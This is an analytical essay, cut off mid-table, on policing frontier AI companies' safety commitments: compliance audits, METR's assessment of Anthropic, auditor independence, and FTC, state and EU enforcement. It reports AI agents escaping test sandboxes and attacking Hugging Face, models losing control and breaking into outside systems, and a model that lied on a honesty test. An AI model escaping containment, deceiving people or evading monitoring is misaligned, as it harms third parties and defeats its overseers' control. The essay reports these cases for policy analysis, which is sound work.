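Aidan Homewood and colleagues made the most detailed proposal for compliance reviews in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). They work through six practical questions:

1. Who should do the review?
2. What information should the reviewer use?
3. How should the reviewer assess compliance?
4. How much of the result should the public see?
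5. How should the findings affect decisions about developing and releasing models?
6. When should reviews take place?

For each question they describe a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach, so a company can start small. They expect reviews to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also warn that a review could leak secrets, be expensive and damage the company's reputation, though they think methods from other industries would reduce these problems. A company will naturally see damage to its reputation as a drawback, but for outsiders it is much of the purpose of a review, because a breach that never becomes public rarely has consequences.

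A reviewer could reliably check whether OpenAI follows its 30-minute rule for security alerts involving its model Astra. In a modest review, they would read the rule and ask managers whether staff follow it, while a thorough review would involve drawing fifty alerts at random from the company's logs and comparing their times with the 30-minute limit. Even a thorough reviewer could not verify whether safeguards meet OpenAI's standard that they "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, and could confirm only that someone at OpenAI had decided they did.

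### Four levels of assurance

Two audits with the same name can differ greatly in thoroughness. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier developers, proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Miles Brundage, the institute's founder and a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote the paper with colleagues. The last column below applies each level to a hypothetical claim that a company's bioweapon filters screen all of its traffic.

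| Level | What the auditors do | How they might check the filters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examine a particular system for a limited time, with limited access and much reliance on what the company supplies | Send dangerous requests through the public product and read the company's account of the rest |
| 2 | See more internal information, talk to more staff and look at how the company is run | Read the filter settings for every group of users and interview the engineers |
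| 3 | Have deep access for long enough to depend much less on the company's good faith | Draw their own samples from the logs over many months |
| 4 | Verify continuously, by methods that hold up even if the company tries to deceive them | Monitor records that the company cannot alter without the auditors noticing |

Anthropic's eleven-month gap in filtering contractors' conversations shows why the level of an audit matters. Auditors at level 1 could have tested the public product, found that the filters worked and missed the gap. At level 2 they might have noticed it in the settings, and at level 3 they would very probably have found unfiltered conversations in the logs.

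Brundage and colleagues treat level 1 as roughly the best of current practice and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They call level 4 "treaty-grade" because governments might rely on it in an international agreement, but nobody yet knows how to reach it. METR has acknowledged how far off that is. Anthropic was unusually generous in sharing both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but METR still said afterwards that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

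### METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026

METR had much deeper access to a company the following year. Its staff worked on an assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year's work for one person. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's own list of what it studied also includes forecasts for a future model, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) on the thezvi blog.

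Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. METR therefore mainly checked the company's claims, though it also did a good deal of original research. Its work probably belongs around level 2 on the four-level scale.

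METR's main finding, published on 5 November, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa adds that most but not all of the team held this view.

The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR varied other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

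Including other developers' models gave a lower figure, 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. An unusually slow period before October 2025 would also make the rise look bigger. The doubling is a reasonable central estimate, but anyone who quotes it without the range claims more than METR did. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". That summary leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks, and most people who hear of an audit hear only a one-sentence summary like this.

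METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated that as very loose evidence, with good reason, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

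### What the August report left out

METR's access mattered most when METR compared what Anthropic had told the public with what the company knew. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company had publicly said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version of Anthropic's risk report gave a central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

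METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its review, METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Strictly speaking, 1.97 is less than two, and nobody has shown that Anthropic published a false sentence. The rounding matters mainly because the company's policy takes effect at a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the policy's two conditions: Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI rather than to extra computing power or other inputs. A public reader in August would have thought the company was safely below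 its threshold, while somebody with the private report would have thought it was about to cross the threshold or already had.

This is a strong argument for letting outsiders see both versions of a report. The correction also came twelve weeks late, so a government that wanted to act on the August report would have had the wrong impression throughout that time.

### Reading a partly redacted audit

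Anthropic did not need METR's consent to make its redactions, which covered most of the key evidence. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made them and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

Anthropic said it feared helping competitors, and Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, also argued that the details were commercially sensitive. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it. The reason may be respectable, but the company could also use it to withhold embarrassing evidence, and a reader cannot tell which kind of material was removed.

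A reader can still learn different amounts from different parts of the assessment:

- **The benchmark trend:** METR published its analysis and the results under other assumptions, so outsiders can argue with it properly.
- **The share due to AI:** METR published its estimate, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.
- **Bottlenecks and forecasts:** Anthropic redacted the details, so readers know little more than that METR studied them.

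The dispute about AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration shows what readers lose through redaction. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounts for less than half of it. In his model, software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times the computing available for experiments to the power 0.45. If AI doubles the labour and the computing stays the same, progress is about 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its computing for experiments, progress is twice as fast.

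Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers work faster has every reason to buy them more computing, and that METR's figure for AI's contribution includes some acceleration that came from that computing. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration, but the computing a company uses for experiments is separate. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the company may have bought the extra computing only because AI made it worth having. The rest depends on facts that METR saw and Tadepalli did not. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and saw only the public version, accepted METR's view and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

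Even readers who trust METR's honesty have reason to be cautious about the redacted parts. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. Another competent team might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, so the 80% is best read as one expert group's opinion. Readers can be somewhat more confident that Anthropic didn't use its redactions to silence criticism, because METR's most awkward conclusions still appeared.

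Redactions did less damage to METR's GPT-5 report than to the Anthropic assessment, where they removed most of the argument. On the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato listed what METR had left out, mainly details of the assurance checklist and longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions.

A second team could read the unredacted version and publish only whether it agreed. This would restore some of what the public lost to redaction without revealing anything useful to a competitor. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should want to see the full text and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it. Either step would be an improvement if the new readers understood the evidence and Anthropic had not chosen them.

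METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between improving capabilities and safety work. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also removed this subject from the assessment partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. People had argued over the same sort of figure after OpenAI's 20% pledge two years earlier, and an outside check could have settled the question for one company.

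### Testing by governments

A government doesn't depend on AI developers for income, and it may know things about cyberattacks that no private evaluator does. On 2 June 2026, President Trump's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026) gave several federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

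Developers who choose to take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They also work with the government to select those partners. Trump ruled out using the order to create a compulsory licence for new models, so developers can skip the test.

The administration finished the framework by 3 August. An official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 9 September, a coalition of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 27 other organisations wrote to the president asking him to publish it. The coalition ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left.

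ARI and its allies accept that some parts may need to stay secret, but they object to hiding the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They argue that a framework only the largest companies have seen could favour those companies over smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needs to read it before writing its own rules. They also point out that early access brings the power to restrict what everyone else may use. Trump's ban on licensing only partly addresses that last worry, because a company may find it hard to refuse an informal request from the agencies that have just tested its model.

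The coalition is right about the standards. An examiner can publish what an exam covers and what counts as a pass without publishing the questions. Currently, someone who hears that a model has been through the federal review can conclude only that the government had a chance to test it for one kind of danger. They don't know what the testers found, whether the company changed anything in response, or whether the agencies mostly wanted an early look at a useful tool.

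### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A more familiar problem with most private auditors is that the company they examine chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the best experiment on this, which involved factories in western India.

The state of Gujarat required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The state had some rules against conflicts of interest, including a limit on how many years in a row an auditor could work for the same plant, but an auditor who reported a violation could still expect to lose the customer.

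The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants. They picked about half at random and changed the arrangements for them:

1. The regulator assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover doing the work properly.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random 20% of the sites and measured again.
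4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers' readings.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The researchers also sent engineers to those plants to check the auditors' reports. The auditors reported that 7% of these plants broke the legal limit for particulates (essentially soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit.

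Auditors under the new arrangements were 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as within the limit. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly where the regulator had assigned and paid them, so it is hard to blame the false readings on a few dishonest firms. Plants under the new arrangements also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

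The trial shows that outside auditors can produce almost worthless reports when the companies they inspect choose and pay them, and that changing the auditors' incentives can fix much of this without replacing the auditors. The researchers changed several things together, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from the fee, the repeat visits or the bonus.

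### How independent are AI auditors?

METR takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, so it avoids the most obvious problem with the pollution audits in Gujarat, where factories paid their own auditors. It does accept free use of the companies' models, and says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens, the units in which companies sell use of a model.

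Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that a bank cannot remove its supervisor, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also says that METR has only about 35 employees, compared with Anthropic's thousands. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that the free tokens METR receives are worth a great deal of money and that some of its funding comes, through other organisations, from investors in Anthropic.

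Gyges is right about the comparison with banks. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to be useful is harder to reconcile with what METR has published. METR said publicly that the February report did not support its own conclusion and that the August report understated the acceleration. An auditor in Gujarat who did that to a factory would have lost business. METR also disclosed that one member of the autumn team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. It had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

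Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial conditions reasonably well, apart from the tokens. Its operational independence is less clear, because it could not do this sort of work without access from Anthropic. METR notes that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access. It has apparently resisted that pressure for years, but readers cannot see any criticism it decided not to make.

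The six companies in the White House accord are due to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026. Unless the White House adds further rules, each company will pick its auditor, pay it and negotiate what it may see and publish. Gujarat's auditors worked under the same conditions when they reported that 7% of plants were in violation, when the actual figure was 59%. AI auditors may well behave better, since they have more public attention and some of them care a great deal about the risks. But accounting and consulting firms that want repeat business will face much the same temptation as Gujarat's engineers did.

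The Gujarat reforms would need some adapting. The White House task force, or a body it trusts, could keep a list of qualified auditors, exclude those with a conflict of interest and choose among the rest at random. Companies could pay into a common fund according to their size, and the fund could pay auditors a fixed fee. A company worried about its secrets might be allowed to reject one auditor without giving a reason. However, there are few qualified auditors, and choosing at random among three candidates who all hope to work for the same six companies would not make them very independent.

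Repeat checks would be easier to introduce because they need only a second team and a random sample. For example, after an auditor had examined fifty of a company's claims, the second team would pick ten at random and check them again from the original data. This works best for claims that are as measurable as a smokestack reading, such as whether filters were on or how quickly staff answered an alert. It works much less well for a judgement like METR's 80%, because two honest teams could disagree and no measurement could show which was right.

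## What can be done when a company breaks a commitment?

An auditor who discovers that a company has broken a commitment can usually only report it, so others have to impose consequences. Journalists, staff and customers can sometimes do that, but they can't compel the company to respond. Governments can, and since January 2026 California has been able to penalise a large developer simply for departing from its own published safety rules.

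### Press, staff, customers and investors

Criticism works best when it threatens something the company needs and the company can fix the problem without giving up much. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreements could have silenced the people most likely to know about a broken safety promise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised within days. By the end of the month, the company had promised not to take back anyone's equity and had released most former employees from the agreements. Piper had the documents, OpenAI needed to keep recruiting the sort of people the agreements had angered, and dropping them did not delay any products.

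Critics had less effect on xAI. Its safety framework of August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK test. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when the model works as an agent. xAI kept Grok Code Fast 1 on the market. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. The company may have started to take its rule seriously, or it may have trained the model until it passed.

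Staff have more leverage than most critics because they are hard to replace, but they rarely agree on what to demand. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in 2026 that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development, and that an Anthropic researcher had publicly quit over safety. It also reported that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI about its models' attack on Hugging Face "to little avail". A politician who writes a letter without a subpoena has no more power to compel a company than any other critic.

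Customers can leave, but they seldom know about a breach, and the main competitors may have loosened the same promise. Investors may even oppose the commitment. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that the people who pay for billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Their claim is probably too sweeping, since investors also lose money when a company's models attack somebody and a state sues. But investors have little reason to object to a broken promise that nobody punishes.

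### When a broken promise counts as deception

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, can use it against a company that made a promise voluntarily, because customers may have relied on the promise. To prove deception, the agency has to show that:

1. The company made a claim, or left out something important.
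2. The claim or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable customer.
3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what customers bought or did.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not have to prove that a company intended to deceive anyone. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users. Facebook settled and accepted an order governing its future conduct. After the FTC concluded that Facebook had violated the order, the company agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion. A company usually pays much less for a first breach than for violating an order, partly because a 2021 Supreme Court decision limited the agency's power to recover money.

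An AI developer is most exposed to legal action when it makes a definite claim about its present conduct, for example that it runs dangerous tests only on isolated computers. A statement like "We aim to lead on safety" is too vague to be false. A case over OpenAI's 20% computing pledge would be difficult. The pledge can be read in several ways, and it would be hard to show that many people subscribed to ChatGPT because of it.

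On 30 September 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the FTC was investigating both companies, amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. Two weeks later, the FTC sent them civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena for gathering evidence before a possible lawsuit, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to a summary of what Curi's source said in *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency wants to compare what the companies told customers with what happened.

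Curi's source also said that the FTC planned to make senior executives testify, and Axios later reported that the agency had demanded testimony from some at Anthropic. By early December it had announced no case against either company. An investigation can still obtain evidence that a voluntary audit can't, because Anthropic can't simply remove a subject from a federal subpoena the way it could remove one from METR's assessment partway through.

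### California's case against OpenAI

American states have their own laws against deception, and their attorneys general have moved faster than the FTC. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging, among other things, that they had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, a group of states told OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) they intended to take "decisive action".

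California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments strong enough to contain them. Bonta alleges that the July attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in earlier weeks that agents were escaping. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. It has since told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

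The complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and of obstructing the investigation. Bonta says the company responded to the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

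OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He added that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The comparison is fair for the technical problem, since models from Anthropic, Meta and Google have also broken into outside systems during tests. But it is not a defense against the claim of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own testing.

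Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, explains that the suit rests on two older laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which can add up to a large sum if a court counts each misled customer separately. Public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community. Attorney General Bonta could bring a nuisance claim even if OpenAI had never promised anything, so a developer can't avoid such a claim by keeping quiet about safety.

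No court has yet decided whether any of this is true or whether nuisance law applies. Lawsuits of this size can take years, while OpenAI has been releasing major models every couple of months. A judge could order changes sooner, but would first need to be fairly confident about what a safe test environment looks like.

### What a company tells investors

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of those shares sue if the statement contained an important falsehood or misleading omission. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The company's directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, so they have a reason to check the statement.

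In its amended S-1 of November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. This is the clearest case so far of a safety commitment entering a securities filing. Suppose the company had instead said it was comfortably below the threshold, while its internal estimates suggested otherwise. If the share price later fell because Anthropic had to pay for stronger safeguards, people who had bought the shares could try to recover their losses.

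Anthropic based its statement partly on what it expected from future models, and an expectation is harder to prove false than a measurement. But in 2015 the Supreme Court held that even an honest opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undermine the basis for that opinion. A company therefore can't fully protect itself by writing "we expect" or "we believe". This may be why Anthropic was more forthcoming in the filing than in the technical document it had published a day earlier, although the two documents also covered different things, which could explain the difference.

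Securities law is an unreliable way to enforce safety promises because it protects investors who lose money. If a company skips a promised test and releases its model early, and its share price then rises, its shareholders have no losses to recover. The company can also reduce its liability by warning investors that it may change its safety policies or fail to follow them. These warnings are easy to add, and once every developer includes them, the public can learn almost nothing from them about which promises are at risk of being broken.

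### Laws that bind companies to their own frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the text of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, removes the need to find a deceived customer or an investor who lost money. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must:

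- Publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside testing, security and the internal use of models.
- Publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification.
- Summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and their results, when it releases a new frontier model.
- Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
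- Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

Only the attorney general can sue for a breach, and the penalty depends on its severity, up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. A California Assembly analysis lists the reduction among several concessions, along with the good-faith exemption and a narrower definition of reportable incidents.

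KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that, under the narrower definition, OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack to the state. Companies must report most kinds of incident only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, which for property means more than $1 billion in damage. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. KQED says the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but this is less certain than the point about injuries, because the exemption covers tests intended to provoke deception and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack.

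A report would have told the public little anyway, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the state will publish an annual summary, but the information in it will be anonymized and aggregated.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI wanted companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter security requirements throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but he also thought the safeguards might be necessary. If California kept the existing $500 million threshold for the new duties,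 most start-ups would be exempt.

New York's law is similar but will not take effect until 1 January 2027. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, which lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

New York's attorney general will also be able to enforce parts of the RAISE Act, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Governor Hochul's amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

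The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can do so. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the act, while others have to show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

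| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

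For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, equal to the maximum penalties for 1,500 violations in California. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order it withdrawn from the market. But it has had these powers for only four months, its investigations of technology companies often take years, and no fine on a frontier developer is publicly known.

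Several bills on frontier AI are before Congress, but none had become law by early December 2026. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that would build on state laws including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

### The Midas Project's accusations against OpenAI

The Midas Project made the first prominent accusation under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes it as the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive proof that the model had reached that level.

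According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project argued that a High rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place before release. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown in its tests. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report.

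OpenAI's staff may always have intended the looser reading, but the company published the clarification alongside the model, when the stricter reading would have delayed the release. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. A court might agree with either side. SB 53's good-faith exemption would not settle the matter, because it protects a company's statements and does not excuse a failure to follow its own framework.

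The Midas Project's accusation in September was simpler. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI committed in the framework to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

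OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It had published assessments of these models under its Preparedness Framework, which it still treats as the foundation of its approach. That could be a reasonable answer for cyberattacks and weapons, which both documents cover, but it is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess.

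If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems not to have followed its framework, and if it assigned them privately, it should have summarised the results when it released the models, as the law requires. OpenAI could still argue that its published evaluations contain the substance of those results under other names, and a court would have to compare the documents to decide. If the court counted each missing tier as a separate violation, four categories across three releases would make twelve violations, with a maximum total penalty of $12 million.

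The Midas Project cannot take either accusation to court itself. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December it had not announced any penalty under SB 53. The title page of the office's November complaint cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws instead. SB 53 may still play a part, because California's unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws. The state probably chose the older laws partly because they let a judge order OpenAI to change its conduct, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine.

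### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

OpenAI faced the September accusation because it had made a specific written commitment. A company that had promised only to "consider" loss of control would have been much harder to accuse. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". If the law punishes companies for breaking their own rules, their lawyers will advise them to write fewer and looser ones.

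A dispute over Google's Gemini 3 shows how loose wording protects a company. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released an updated version of the model's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Most people would call that increase material, but the framework gives no figure that would prove it. Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further ones.

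The best evidence for the objection comes from Anthropic. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. OpenAI similarly says its Preparedness Framework includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements", while its Frontier Governance Framework concentrates on specific regulatory duties.

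Separating the documents may not work as well as companies hope. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also fits the voluntary policies fairly well. The attorney general could therefore argue that those policies are binding too, though no court has considered the question. The law also bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk in general, so a developer that lied about following its voluntary policy could still face a penalty.

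It is harder to show that the law made promises weaker overall. Zhu found that companies mostly loosened their existing commitments, as we would expect if the objection were right. But commercial pressure would produce the same pattern, and Anthropic attributed its retreat from stricter promises largely to its competitors. Meta and Google, which operate under the same laws, strengthened more old commitments than they weakened in their latest revisions. The law is probably a better explanation for why some companies now keep two documents than for the general loosening.

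Legislators can limit the problem by setting a minimum that companies' policies must meet. SB 53 sets a weak one, because a company has to describe its approach to each of the ten subjects but can choose an undemanding approach. The European code is more specific and names four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess, including loss of control. The same four appear in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to address both the European code and SB 53. The European minimum therefore seems to have led OpenAI to make a promise that its Preparedness Framework lacked, and SB 53 then made that promise enforceable in California.

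Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Gallagher cites, considers SB 53's flexibility a strength because the technology changes too quickly for officials to choose the right standards. He is probably right about technical thresholds, which would soon be out of date. Gallagher proposes copying financial accounting, where an expert body writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees that body, so that companies don't write the standards they are audited against.

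Some minimum rules would go out of date slowly because they concern procedure. A legislature could require every large developer to test for a fixed list of dangers, state in advance which results would stop a release, and publish the results on the day of release. It could also require a company to keep following its old framework for 90 days after announcing a weaker one. Companies would still choose many of their own safeguards, but they could no longer avoid a commitment by weakening it in the week it was due.

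## Do shared rules change what it pays competing firms to do?

A company that adopts a strict safety rule alone bears the cost while its rivals can carry on as before. If the rivals adopt the same rule, no company falls behind by obeying it, but any company could get ahead by secretly breaking it. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out which effect is stronger under given assumptions.

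### Two labs, careful or fast

Suppose two labs are each about to train a new model. Each can be either fast or careful, where being careful means testing thoroughly and delaying the release if the tests go badly. The payoffs below are invented and represent everything a lab cares about, including profit, reputation and the chance of a disaster.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B is fast |
|---|---|---|
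| **Lab A is careful** | 6 each | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
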